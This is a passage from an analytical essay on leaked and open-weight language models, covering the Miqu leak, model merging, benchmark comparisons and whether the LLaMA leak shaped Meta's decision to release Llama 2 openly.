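Meta regained the lead in 2024. According to Lambert and Brand, its share of new derivatives peaked at 44% that August, just after the release of Llama 3.1, and had fallen to 11% by February 2026. The share for Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

Hugging Face's own totals also put Qwen ahead of Llama, although they too depend on the counting rule. In March 2026 it reported more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 counting every model with a Qwen tag. Its summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, gave 151,448 Qwen derivatives, 4.7 times the figure for Llama, which implies about 32,000 Llama derivatives across all generations. By the end of November the Qwen figure had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the latest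 edition.

Having many derivatives does not seem to give a base model a lasting advantage. Llama lost its lead despite having the best-known name, thousands of existing models and the most familiar tools. A developer who has spent a few hundred dollars fine-tuning one base model can usually fine-tune a better one on the same data, as LMSYS did when it moved Vicuna to Llama 2, so each new base model competes largely on its merits. The AI Wire's summary attributes Qwen's position to frequent releases, a wide range of sizes and a permissive licence. The original LLaMA also came in several sizes, but Meta never updated it and its licence ruled out commercial use.

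Lambert and Brand note that Llama still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives during a year in which Meta released few models. Habit may explain part of that, but these developers were mostly using later generations that Meta had released to everyone. Any advantage the leak gave models built on the first LLaMA seems to have lasted only months.

The llama.cpp software is still in use, and its current file format, GGUF, is a common way to run Qwen models at home. The AI Wire reported that Hugging Face had 28,531 Qwen models in that format by the summer of 2026, and that Qwen's own developers had published only 54 of them.

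## The Miqu leak and the models built on it

Around 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face without saying who had made it. By then anyone could lawfully download Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7B and several other good models, so Miqu had far stronger competition than LLaMA had in March 2023.

### Where Miqu came from

An anonymous user posted a link to the files on 4chan the same day, and people started looking for the developer. VentureBeat reported that the instructions on the model's page were to use Mistral's prompt format. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist, wondered whether "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized".

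The best clue to Miqu's origin came on 30 January from Teortaxes, an X user whose post Demirkol (2024) reproduced in *Mistral Medium leak confirmed*. Teortaxes compared Miqu's answers with those of Mistral Medium, a closed model available only online, and found the same phrasing even in Russian. A prankster might have trained another model on well-known puzzles, but would be unlikely to have copied Mistral Medium's phrasing in Russian as well.

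Some people suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model. In December the company had released Mixtral by posting a torrent link with no explanation, as Willison noted in *Mixtral of experts*. On 31 January Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had retrained that model from Llama 2 as soon as the company had access to its whole computing cluster, and the pretraining finished on the day Mistral 7B came out.

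Miqu's retraining from Llama 2 finished on 27 September 2023, about four months before the model leaked. Llama 2 had been public only since 18 July, so the retraining probably took no more than 71 days. Miqu was therefore derived from an authorised open-weight model.

Mensch's post didn't mention Mistral Medium, although Demirkol's headline treats it and Miqu as the same model. The matching answers suggest that Miqu was an early version of Medium. Mistral had months after September to improve the online model, so Medium's test scores aren't reliable as scores for Miqu, and this section uses only tests of the leaked files.

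Unlike Meta with LLaMA, Mistral didn't try to have the files removed. Instead, Mensch proposed an edit to Miqu's page titled *Might consider attribution*, and the history of miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* shows that the uploader accepted it. When another user reported the upload in the Hugging Face thread *Ethical issue(s)* and asked for its removal, others promised to upload it again or share it by torrent. The three files were still on the site about a year later.

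wolfram, who made several Miqu derivatives, argued that Mistral couldn't have the model removed because nobody can hold copyright in weights. That is one user's legal opinion. Hugging Face had removed copies of LLaMA at Meta's request, so Mistral could at least have asked.

### What the leaked files lacked

Miqu Dev uploaded three quantized files, all in llama.cpp's format. Dividing each file's size in bits by the model's 69 billion weights gives the average number of bits per weight.

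| Version | Size | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Q2_K | 25.5 GB | 3.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 41.4 GB | 4.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 48.8 GB | 5.7 |
| Full 16-bit weights (not leaked) | 138 GB | 16 |

The leaker may have started with only one of these files. Nexesenex pointed out in *An interesting yet useless consideration over the fp16 being out or not* that the smallest file is the size that llama.cpp's 2-bit method produced in January 2024. Earlier versions of the method made larger files. Mistral had probably given the customer the model before January, so the leaker probably made the smallest file from a larger one. Another user found the same internal label, "D:\HF", in all three files, which suggests that one person prepared them all for the upload.

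The files were ready to run but awkward to train, because the usual training programs take 16-bit weights in a different format. The Hugging Face user 152334H therefore converted the Q5 file to 16 bits. Featherless AI's *miqu-1-70b-sf* (2024) dates this conversion to 30 January, two days after the leak.

Converting the weights back to 16-bit doesn't undo the rounding. With steps of 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. The conversion stores 0.2 as a 16-bit number but can't recover 0.234, because every weight between 0.15 and 0.25 also became 0.2. The Q5 file has finer steps, so its errors are smaller, but they can't be reversed either. The converted file is nearly three times as large but contains no more information about the original weights.

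152334H checked the conversion by asking both versions for the same piece of flowery prose. The answers matched for 22 words and then diverged, which is normal when tiny numerical differences change one word and the model continues from there. An earlier conversion by another user had arranged some of the numbers wrongly. 152334H's version sometimes failed to end its answers, according to Shinoji Research's *Senku-70B-Full*.

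People who wanted other file sizes had to round the weights a second time. *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat* is a set of such files made from the Q5 version, the best one available.

The lost precision probably mattered less for fine-tuning than it sounds, because QLoRA compresses the frozen weights to 4 bits anyway. The model's size was a bigger obstacle. LLaMA had a 7B version that hobbyists could fine-tune on one gaming card, while Miqu came only in a size that needs about 48 GB of GPU memory even with QLoRA.

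The leak also didn't include a base model. Mistral had already trained Miqu to follow instructions, so a developer who wanted a different character had to train over its existing habits, which could be hard to remove. One user who wanted a sarcastic assistant told a Miqu derivative several times not to apologise after its jokes, but it kept softening them.

### Merging models

An undated copy of the page for 152334H's conversion lists 50 merges, 25 fine-tuned models, 14 quantized copies and 13 adapters among its direct descendants. *Merging* combines the weights of finished models without further training, so it needs no training data and very little computing. That made it attractive for a model as large as Miqu.

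The simplest way to merge two models is to average their weights. If a weight is 0.20 in one and 0.30 in the other, the merged model uses 0.25. This only works well if the models have the same architecture and, usually, were trained from the same base model. Otherwise, weights in the same position have unrelated functions. Mistral had started from Llama 2 70B when it trained Miqu, so Miqu met both conditions with every other derivative of that model. Hobbyists could therefore merge it with the derivatives other people had built over the previous six months.

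Spherical interpolation, or SLERP, is a variant of averaging. It treats a block of weights as an arrow with a length and a direction. For two arrows **a** and **b** of equal length, with an angle *θ* between them, the merged arrow is

(sin((1 − *t*)*θ*) · **a** + sin(*tθ*) · **b**) / sin *θ*

where *t* is the share given to **b**. If both arrows have length 1 and point at right angles to each other, their plain average has a length of only 0.71. SLERP with *t* = 0.5 points in the same direction but keeps the length at 1, so the merged weights aren't weaker than the originals.

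DARE works with the differences between each model and a shared base. It drops a random share *p* of the differences and divides the rest by 1 − *p*. With *p* = 0.5, a difference of 0.004 becomes either 0 or 0.008, so the average stays the same. Dropping differences makes the models' changes interfere with each other less. The linear version then adds the remaining differences from all the models to the base.

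A cruder method stacks layers from one or more models to make a larger one, which hobbyists call a frankenmerge. Miqu has 80 layers, and text passes through them in order. For *miqu-1-120b*, wolfram used layers 1–20, then 11–30, then 21–40, and so on up to 61–80. These seven blocks total 140 layers and about 120 billion weights, compared with Miqu's 69 billion. wolfram also made *miqu-1-103b* from three blocks of 40 layers, and *miquliz-120b* by alternating blocks from Miqu and lzlv, another 70B model.

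It isn't obvious why running text through the same layers twice should help, since the larger model has learned nothing new, but some users were enthusiastic about miqu-1-120b. One called it "slow as Christmas" but was close to cancelling a ChatGPT subscription because of it. In Hugging Face's *Performance*, a user who had tested more than 80 models wrote that it was only the second, after ChatGPT, to pass a test of stylised writing completely, though it repeated itself and was unreliable at poems. As wolfram understood it, Hugging Face's leaderboard couldn't yet test models of that size, so there was little evidence besides such private tests.

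The merging technique didn't depend on Miqu. wolfram had copied the idea from earlier merges, and after Meta released Llama 3, Labonne applied the same seven-block recipe to it, as a model page on FriendliAI shows.

### The main derivatives

| Date (2024) | Model | Maker | Method | Main use | Downloads in one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | miqu-1-70b-sf | 152334H | Conversion to 16 bits | Starting point for others | 354 |
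| 31 January | MiquMaid v1 | Undi and IkariDev | Fine-tuning | Role-play | 81 |
| 6 February | Senku-70B | Shinoji Research | QLoRA | General chat | – |
| 29 February | Midnight-Miqu v1.0 | sophosympatheia | SLERP merge | Role-play and stories | – |
| 11 March | Midnight-Miqu v1.5 | sophosympatheia | DARE merge | Role-play and stories | 5,399 |
| 5 April | MiquMaid v3 | Undi and IkariDev | Fine-tuning, then a merge of six models | Role-play | 551 |
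| Undated | miqu-1-120b | wolfram | Stacked layers | General chat | 57 |

The download figures cover different months, so they are only a rough guide to popularity.

The first derivatives appeared almost at once. Featherless AI dates MiquMaid v1 to the day after 152334H's conversion and calls it a quick experimental training run. spuuntries put a compressed copy on the hosting service Replicate, where it has been run about 14,100 times, many more than its monthly downloads would suggest. For version 3, Undi and IkariDev trained Miqu on role-play conversations, then merged the result with both earlier MiquMaids and three Miqu derivatives by other people. NeverSleep's *MiquMaid*, a list of the whole series, gives 5 April as its last update.

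Backyard AI's *Senku Full 70B* (2024) dates Senku to 6 February, nine days after the leak. Shinoji Research trained a rank-32 adapter in one pass through SlimOrca, a public set of instructions and answers. About 95% of the improvement on held-out examples came in the first quarter of the training, so the training probably mainly adjusted Miqu to the format and style of the new answers. Shinoji Research released both the adapter and the full model. It didn't need to avoid distributing the original weights by publishing only a difference file, as the Stanford team did in 2023, because Mistral had left the leaked copy online.

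sophosympatheia made the first Midnight-Miqu by merging Miqu with Midnight Rose, an earlier storytelling model, and the second by adding Tess-70B, a fine-tuned Miqu. Featherless AI dates them to 29 February and 11 March. For version 1.5, sophosympatheia also tried Senku and other partners but got much better results with Tess.

None of these people had a licence from Mistral. *Midnight Miqu 70B v1.5* warns that all Miqu derivatives are "only suitable for personal use". 152334H added a licence to the conversion, allowing nearly everything except merging, but conceded that it couldn't apply to copies people already had. The licence had little force anyway, because anyone could repeat the conversion from the leaked files.

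Miqu has more derivatives than the 102 direct descendants of 152334H's conversion. Midnight-Miqu v1.5 alone has 14 listed descendants, and some people worked from other conversions. Even so, Miqu seems to have had far fewer derivatives than LLaMA, which probably had more than 1,000 on Hugging Face within five months, when the site was much smaller. Miqu also led to no new software comparable to llama.cpp. Its users ran it with llama.cpp, fine-tuned it with QLoRA and used an existing program called mergekit to merge it.

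### How good Miqu was

Miqu was clearly better than Llama 2 70B, the model Mistral had started from. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 152334H's conversion of Miqu scored 75.5% on MMLU, compared with the 68.9% that Meta reported for Llama 2 70B. It scored 74.0% in 152334H's own run, which had no worked examples in the prompt.

Most of the excitement about Miqu came from its score on EQ-Bench, a test in which a model reads a tense dialogue and predicts how strongly a character feels several emotions. TechBriefly (2024) quoted a user who ran the test locally and reported a score of 83.5, higher than Mistral Medium and every other model except GPT-4. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that Miqu mostly matched or beat Mixtral in early community tests.

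Small gaps on EQ-Bench don't mean much. A user in Hugging Face's *Is the difference really significant?* gave scores of 82.91 for Miqu and 83.17 for a derivative called miiqu, and pointed out that repeated runs of the same model typically vary by about 2.9%. That is 2.4 points at these scores, and Senku's 85.09 is only 2.2 points above Miqu's score, so Senku may be no better. Shinoji Research tried two prompt formats for Senku. The second raised its EQ-Bench score from 84.89 to 85.09 but lowered its score on the maths test GSM8K from 77.2 to 71.0.

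The leaderboard's older tests show little gain from Senku's training either:

| Test | Miqu (converted) | Senku |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 73.0 | 71.5 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 88.6 | 87.9 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 75.5 | 75.2 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 69.4 | 62.0 |
| Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 85.3 | 84.8 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 67.7 | 71.3 |
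| **Average** | **76.6** | **75.4** |

Senku did better only at maths. Hugging Face's *MT-Bench Results* gives it 7.99, about the same as GPT-3.5-turbo's 7.94 and a full point below GPT-4. A 7B model scored 7.96 in the same run, so the test wasn't separating models well at that level. Still, the claim that a Miqu derivative had overtaken GPT-4 rests on EQ-Bench alone. fblgit, another Hugging Face user, was still calling Senku "undefeated" there on 18 February.

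### When authorised models caught up

Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024, 81 days after the leak. Several earlier models could also have replaced Miqu. The MMLU scores in the table come from the models' developers, except for Miqu's, and the memory figures are calculated at half a byte per weight.

| Model | Developer | Public release | Days after the leak | Weights | Memory at 4 bits | MMLU |
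|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-72B | Alibaba | 30 November 2023 | Before it | 72 billion | 36 GB | 77.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral | 8 December 2023 | Before it | 47 billion | 23 GB | 70.6 |
| Miqu | Mistral | Leaked 28 January 2024 | 0 | 69 billion | 34 GB | 75.5 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | Alibaba | 4 February 2024 | 7 | 72 billion | 36 GB | 77.5 |
| DBRX | Databricks | 27 March 2024 | 59 | 132 billion | 66 GB | 73.7 |
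| Command R+ | Cohere | 4 April 2024 | 67 | 104 billion | 52 GB | 75.7 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Mistral | 10 April 2024 | 73 | 141 billion | 70 GB | 77.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | 18 April 2024 | 81 | 70 billion | 35 GB | 79.5 |

Miqu had no head start by MMLU, because Qwen-72B had already been public for two months and scored about two points higher. Qwen-72B was also a true base model released at full precision, which made it better suited than Miqu to serious fine-tuning.

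Miqu's users thought it stood out for being pleasant and reliable in conversation, which MMLU doesn't measure. Qwen1.5 may have matched it there too within a week. According to its developer, david-infinimol, miiqu ranked above Qwen1.5-72B-Chat on EQ-Bench. But miiqu also ranked above Miqu, by just 0.26 points, so this result doesn't put Qwen clearly behind Miqu.

Command R+ is the first of these models with strong evidence from users' votes. Willison (2024), in *Command R+ now ranked 6th on the LMSYS Chatbot Arena*, recorded on 9 April that it had become the leaderboard's highest-ranked non-proprietary model, ahead of one version of GPT-4. But like DBRX and Mixtral 8x22B, it was too large for many Miqu users to run. Two 24 GB gaming cards could hold Miqu's 41.4 GB file, but Command R+ needs about 52 GB at 4 bits.

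Llama 3 removed the reason to use Miqu for general purposes, because it was better and almost exactly the same size. On a harder leaderboard that Hugging Face introduced later, 152334H's conversion of Miqu averaged 28.8. *Challenging Human-Level Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives 36.7 for the instruction-following version of Llama 3 70B. The figure of 81 days is therefore best read as an upper limit on the head start for general use, and for many purposes the head start was a week or nothing.

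Still, Miqu was arguably the best model some people could run in those weeks. The maker of the requantized files called it "probably the best 70b model" they had used, especially in French. Labonne also ranked it among the best open models, if not the best. These were informal judgments made at the height of speculation about the model, usually by people who knew which model they were testing. But a higher MMLU score wouldn't have made Qwen a better choice for someone who wanted to chat in French.

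The leak offered companies very little, because they had no licence for Miqu, while Mixtral 8x7B came with one of the most permissive licences in use. Mistral kept its best models closed. When it released Mistral Large on 26 February, developers could access it only through the company's online service (Willison, 2024, *Mistral Large*). Nexesenex later asked Mistral to publish Medium's full weights for people whose computers couldn't run Mistral Large.

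### Role-play and creative writing

People who used models for role-play and fiction stayed with Miqu longer, probably in part because it could process about 32,000 tokens at once, compared with about 4,000 for Llama 2 and 8,000 for the first Llama 3. A long story soon exceeds 8,000 tokens, and the model can then no longer use the beginning. sophosympatheia listed long context among the things *Midnight Miqu 70B v1.0* had gained from Miqu. Meta didn't offer long context in a Llama model until Llama 3.1, on 23 July 2024, 177 days after the leak.

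Standard tests are a poor guide to these uses. On the harder leaderboard, which opened in June 2024, Midnight-Miqu v1.5 averaged 25.2, below Miqu. It scored lower than Miqu on difficult maths (2.4 against 10.8) but higher on following instructions (61.2 against 51.8). It was downloaded 5,399 times in one month, which fell after the leaderboard opened and so at least three months after the model's release and two months after Llama 3's.

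A creative-writing comparison on Hugging Face, written no earlier than mid-April, ranked Midnight-Miqu v1.5 first among medium-sized models, and WizardLM-2-8x22B and Command R+ first and second among large ones. WizardLM-2 was also the fastest large model on the tester's Mac, at nearly 12 tokens a second, because it uses only part of its weights for each token. Writers whose computers had enough memory for a large model therefore had good authorised alternatives to Miqu by April, while those with smaller machines had more reason to keep using it.

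Without the leak, these users would still have had Midnight Rose and other storytelling models built on Llama 2, but with much shorter context windows. Their makers would probably have gone on merging and fine-tuning whatever models were available, as Undi and IkariDev did when they moved from Miqu to Llama 3.1 for the chat model *Lumimaid-v0.2-70B*. Midnight-Miqu has lasted longer than most. Puter, which gives programmers online access to many models, offers version 1.5 for role-play and creative writing, although the model's maker warned users to keep it to personal use.

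## Whether the LLaMA leak changed what companies released

The figure of a 137-day head start before Llama 2 is right only if Meta would have released that model to everyone on 18 July 2023 even without the leak. Meta might not have done so if it opened Llama 2 because of what people had done with the leaked LLaMA.

Meta had begun training Llama 2 before the leak and was still fine-tuning the chat versions in July, so the leak probably didn't change the release date much. It could more easily have changed the terms, since Meta might otherwise have put Llama 2 behind an application form, as it had done with LLaMA.

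### The debate at Meta before the leak

Meta's executives were already arguing about open release in January 2023, according to people familiar with the discussions cited by The New York Times (2023). About six weeks after ChatGPT came out, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that Meta should match OpenAI's technology. LeCun's researchers in Paris had a language model called Genesis nearly ready and wanted to release it openly. The legal and policy teams objected, reminding Zuckerberg of the uproar over hate speech and misinformation on Meta's platforms. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned that open release could attract regulators.

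In late January Zuckerberg reorganised parts of the company around AI and pushed for a quick release. Meta renamed its Genesis model LLaMA and gave it only to researchers it approved. On X, LeCun explained the restriction by recalling that the last time Meta made a language model available to everyone, "people threw vitriol at our face". *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) identifies that model as Galactica, which Meta had trained on scientific texts. Meta put a chatbot demo of it online in November 2022 and shut it down after three days because it cited papers that didn't exist and wrote about the benefits of eating crushed glass.

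LeCun's team therefore wanted an open release before anyone posted the torrent, and the lawyers had already made their case against one.

### What Meta's people said before Llama 2

In the months after the leak, nobody at Meta seems to have said publicly that it had changed the company's plans. Five days after the torrent appeared, Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research practice. In April Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president for AI research, was still defending the restrictions on LLaMA. She told VentureBeat that many people would have been happy to see it "totally open", but "I don't think that's the responsible thing to do today." Pineau later backed the open release of Llama 2, so if the leak changed her mind, it took more than a month.

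She also told MIT Technology Review (2023) that openness was right for now, but that she didn't know whether Meta would have the same strategy for the next five years.

LeCun had no such doubts. "The platform that will win will be the open one," he said in a May 2023 New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald. He argued that consumers and governments would not embrace AI controlled by a few companies, and that progress was faster in the open. His arguments did not depend on the leak, and the Times reports that he had always argued for open release.

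Zuckerberg discussed Meta's next model with the podcaster Lex Fridman in June. According to The Decoder, he answered safety critics by pointing out how limited LLaMA was and how much larger Google's and OpenAI's models were. He said Meta was still working out how to release the next version. He also said that outsiders had helped Meta, since llama.cpp let it run its own copies of LLaMA with far less computing and other people's fine-tuning experiments gave it ideas for making models safer.

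Some of that benefit came from the leak, since many people improving llama.cpp probably had unapproved copies. This is the best evidence from the time that the leak gave Meta a reason to open Llama 2. But Zuckerberg was talking about everything people had built on LLaMA, including work by approved teams such as Stanford's.

When Llama 2 came out, Zuckerberg gave only the general reason that a more open ecosystem would "unlock more progress" (Fortune, 2023).

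### The senators' letter

The leak also created pressure on Meta to be more careful. In a letter of 6 June (US Senate, 2023), Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley put the word "leak" in quotation marks and told Zuckerberg that Meta should have known the model would spread. They accepted that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating AI, but thought that, for now, developers could correct and control centralised models more effectively. As an example, they described asking for a note from someone pretending to be a person's son who needed money, which LLaMA wrote and ChatGPT refused to write.

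The senators asked whether and how the leak had changed Meta's policies on sharing models. They also asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through an online interface instead. A full answer to the first question would largely settle whether the leak changed Meta's plans, but Meta doesn't seem to have published one.

The letter didn't stop Meta from releasing Llama 2 to businesses and the public six weeks later. VentureBeat had reported in mid-June that the company was planning a version of LLaMA for commercial use. Political pressure may have made Meta test the new models more thoroughly and hold back the 34B version, but Zuckerberg had wanted more safety work in any case.

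### What they remembered later

The most direct evidence that the leak had an effect comes from LeCun, who told Goldman in November 2024 that the level of demand for the leaked model had surprised Meta's leaders. He remembered people writing to him, Zuckerberg and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, to say, "You have to open-source that stuff." The messages led to weekly calls in which the leaders debated whether to release the next model openly. By midsummer Zuckerberg had decided to release it openly, with support from LeCun and Pineau.

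LeCun took part in the debate, and his account explains how the leak could have mattered. Companies that liked the leaked model had good reason to ask Meta for a commercial licence. But he was speaking 16 months after the decision, when Llama was a success, and he had favoured open release from the start.

The weekly calls are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the New York Times reports that Zuckerberg had already announced weekly meetings on AI in January, before the leak. The leak may have added a new question to meetings that would have happened anyway.

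Meta could also see the demand from the applications for access to LLaMA, which eventually numbered more than 100,000. Some applicants would have applied without the leak, and others presumably heard of LLaMA through software and chatbots that spread because of it.

LeCun's other recollections suggest that the motives for openness predated the leak. After leaving Meta, he said he had agreed to Zuckerberg's request for a language model only on condition that it be open and free, according to Windows Central. If so, he had won a promise of openness that LLaMA's restricted release didn't honour. This account is somewhat hard to reconcile with a post on X, reported by The Decoder, in which he described his role in the first LLaMA as "very indirect" but said he had pushed for the open release of Llama 2.

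Pineau doesn't credit the leak in her later statements. In an interview with The Verge soon after Llama 2 came out, reposted by AIPressRoom, she defended Meta's limited openness as a balance between the benefits of sharing and the costs to its business. By October 2025 she had left Meta and was arguing for openness more generally. Amii's *Why Every AI Lab Must Open Its Doors with Joelle Pineau* (2025) summarises her argument that openness lets outsiders find flaws and that a world relying on a few similar models would share their weaknesses.

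Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Goldman that the attempt to restrict access to LLaMA had "felt a bit like Swiss cheese". If other executives agreed, they may have concluded that another application form would bring the same criticism without keeping the weights private. The leak could have influenced Llama 2 in this second way, but nobody at Meta has described the decision in those terms.

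### Meta's commercial reasons

Meta had given away language models before LLaMA, including OPT and Galactica, and it had business reasons to continue. It earns its money from advertising, so it lost less by giving a model away than a company that sells access to one would. Zuckerberg made this argument in a July 2024 essay that Goldman quotes. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, as Meta's apps had long depended on Apple's and Google's app stores. The Llama 2 licence protected Meta's position by limiting how companies with more than 700 million monthly users, mainly its largest rivals, could use the model.

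Court records from a copyright case that authors brought against Meta show that the company expected its generative AI products to bring in $2–3 billion in 2025 and between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over the following decade, Publishers Weekly reports. The forecasts don't show that Meta expected open release to produce that revenue. Abhishek Nagaraj, a business professor at Berkeley, told Goldman that giving Llama away was "hard to justify" on purely economic grounds.

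Habibi also studied which models companies choose to open. The analysis covers 86 language models with MMLU scores and fits the equation

*y* = *α* + *β*(*Q* − *Q*ₒ) + *γX* + *ε*

Here *y* is 1 if the developer released the model openly and 0 if it didn't. *Q* is the model's MMLU score, *Q*ₒ is the score of the best open model at the time, and *X* describes the developer. The estimate of *β* is about −0.01, so a model that led the best open model by 10 points was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be released openly. The model's own score made almost no difference once Habibi controlled for its lead.

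For-profit developers were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely than others to release a model openly. But Google, Meta and Microsoft, the three large technology firms in the data, were 21 points more likely to do so than other for-profit companies, making them about as open as non-profit developers. The 21-point estimate is imprecise because it is based on so few models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3 to 39 points.

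Habibi argues that a large firm can use outsiders' improvements in many of its own products, while a small one needs to sell access to its model. Meta fits this explanation well. Google fits it less well, because it kept its best models closed and opened smaller ones.

The same equation gives a rough estimate of how the leak might have affected Meta's decision. Llama 2 70B scored 68.9 on MMLU, 13.5 points above Falcon-40B, the best authorised model in the earlier comparison, but only 5.5 points above the leaked LLaMA 65B. If a smaller lead really makes companies more willing to release a model, the leak raised the chance of an open Llama 2 by about 8 percentage points, because Meta had less to gain from restricting a model when people already had one nearly as good.

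This estimate is probably too high for commercial users, who couldn't lawfully switch to the leaked model. It also treats a correlation as a cause, and a company would consider more than MMLU. But it leaves out the demand that LeCun described, which could have mattered more.

### How much longer people might have waited

If Meta had restricted Llama 2, the next good authorised substitute for the smaller LLaMA models would have been Mistral 7B. Mistral released it on 27 September 2023, 208 days after the torrent and 71 days after Llama 2.

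The expected extra wait is those 71 days multiplied by how much the leak raised the chance of an open Llama 2. If the increase was the 8 percentage points from Habibi's equation, the extra wait is about 6 days. If the leak raised the chance from 50% to 100%, it is about 36 days, which brings the total head start to roughly 173 days. People who needed something like LLaMA 65B might have waited longer, while some applicants would have got Llama 2 through the form.

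An effect between those two figures seems more likely than no effect. Zuckerberg was still undecided in June, and LeCun says that demand for the leaked model kept him thinking about the question. But Meta had released models before, LeCun was already pressing for openness before the leak, and the business case didn't depend on the leak. So 137 days probably slightly underestimates how long people would have waited without the leak, unless the political reaction slowed Meta down.

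### The Google memo

The leak also worried at least one person at Google. On 4 May, Patel and Ahmad (2023) published an internal document by Luke Sernau, a Google engineer, in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Sernau argued that open-source developers were "lapping" Google and OpenAI, and doing things with $100 and 13 billion weights that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. Google confirmed to MIT Technology Review that an employee had written the memo but said it wasn't an official strategy document, and Patel and Ahmad disagreed with the memo.

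Sernau attributed much of the activity to the leaked weights. Individuals could ignore licences more easily than companies, so they didn't have to wait for "truly open models" to improve. Sernau considered Meta the "one clear winner" because outsiders were improving its architecture for free.

The memo's timeline helped to spread the story of a rush of projects after the leak, but some of its dates are wrong.

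| Project (2023) | Sernau's date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA on a Raspberry Pi | 12 March | 11–12 March |
| Alpaca and Alpaca-LoRA | 13 March | 13 March |
| llama.cpp on a MacBook | 18 March | 10 March |
| Vicuna | 19 March | 30 March |
| GPT4All | 25 March | 28 March |
| Cerebras-GPT | 28 March | 28 March |
| Koala | 3 April | 3 April |

The mistake about llama.cpp reverses cause and effect, because the programmer with the Raspberry Pi was using Gerganov's program. The timeline also leaves out how people got the weights, so the Alpaca team, which had approved access to them, appears simply as part of what followed the leak.

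Later evidence supports some of Sernau's claims. Zuckerberg's remarks about llama.cpp a month later confirm that Meta was benefiting from outside work. Small models also did well at narrow tasks. Habibi notes that MathCoder and WizardCoder, both built on LLaMA models, approached or slightly exceeded GPT-4's published scores on a maths test and a programming test.

Sernau's broader predictions were less accurate. Sernau called the best open chatbots "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT", but Gudibande and colleagues soon found that such models had copied ChatGPT's style much better than its knowledge. Sernau also expected cheap improvements to accumulate on existing models until retraining from scratch became a disadvantage, but developers kept moving to better base models. Cerebras-GPT was much weaker than LLaMA, so it didn't free developers from depending on LLaMA, although Sernau thought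 it had.

Open models caught up for a time. Goldman writes that by July 2024 the largest Llama 3 model matched or beat the best closed models on several benchmarks. But in July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's newest model, which was itself closed at the time, trailed Anthropic's and OpenAI's best on a coding leaderboard.

Sernau wanted Google to publish the weights of its small models, but in May 2023 the company's leaders were moving toward sharing less. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research, told The New York Times that Google wanted to "think more carefully" about giving away details or code. Google did release small open-weight models, called Gemma, in February 2024, but nothing public connects them with Sernau's memo, and Google had released small models openly before.

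Leaks can also make companies more secretive. When CNBC obtained the amount of text Google had used to train its PaLM 2 model that month, the Google researcher Lucas Beyer wrote that such leaks lead to "less openness over time", VentureBeat reported. Leaked weights would presumably worry a company more than a leaked number. Mistral, however, responded mildly to the Miqu leak and continued to release some models while keeping its best ones closed.

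### Muse Spark

Meta's open policy lasted less than three years after Llama 2. In July 2025 The New York Times, as quoted by Siegler, reported that leaders of Meta's new superintelligence lab had discussed abandoning Behemoth, its most powerful open model, for a closed one. Pineau had stepped down that spring, as Fortune reported in *Meta AI research division boss, face of company's 'open-source' approach* (2025), and LeCun left later. On 8 April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without its weights, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy.

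Zuckerberg promised the same day that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). In August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer, under a permissive licence. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg published a long essay alongside the model, warning against letting a few companies or governments control advanced AI. He also wanted the United States to lower its barriers to open models to compete better with China, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).

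On 15 October, 190 days after the closed release, Meta published the weights of a large Muse Spark model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model has 816 billion weights and a licence with "limited commercial terms".

These reversals make it unlikely that the leak permanently committed Meta to open release. The company seems to decide model by model, based on what its competitors are doing and how it plans to make money. Habibi's theory allows for this, since a company can sell access to a model for a while and open it once its lead is worth less. Meta's decision to close Muse Spark doesn't rule out that the leak tipped the decision on Llama 2, because the people who argued for openness in 2023 had left the company by then.

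## Other restricted models, and what a leak would add today

Three other cases help show when a leak matters. Meta restricted access to OPT-175B in 2022, and there is no sign that it leaked. Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's gpt-oss models came to light shortly before their planned releases, in July 2024 and August 2025.

### OPT-175B

Meta announced the OPT models in May 2022. Anyone could download the smaller ones, which have up to 66 billion weights, but researchers had to apply for the largest, OPT-175B. Meta later set similar terms for LLaMA, so OPT-175B looks at first like a comparable model that didn't leak.

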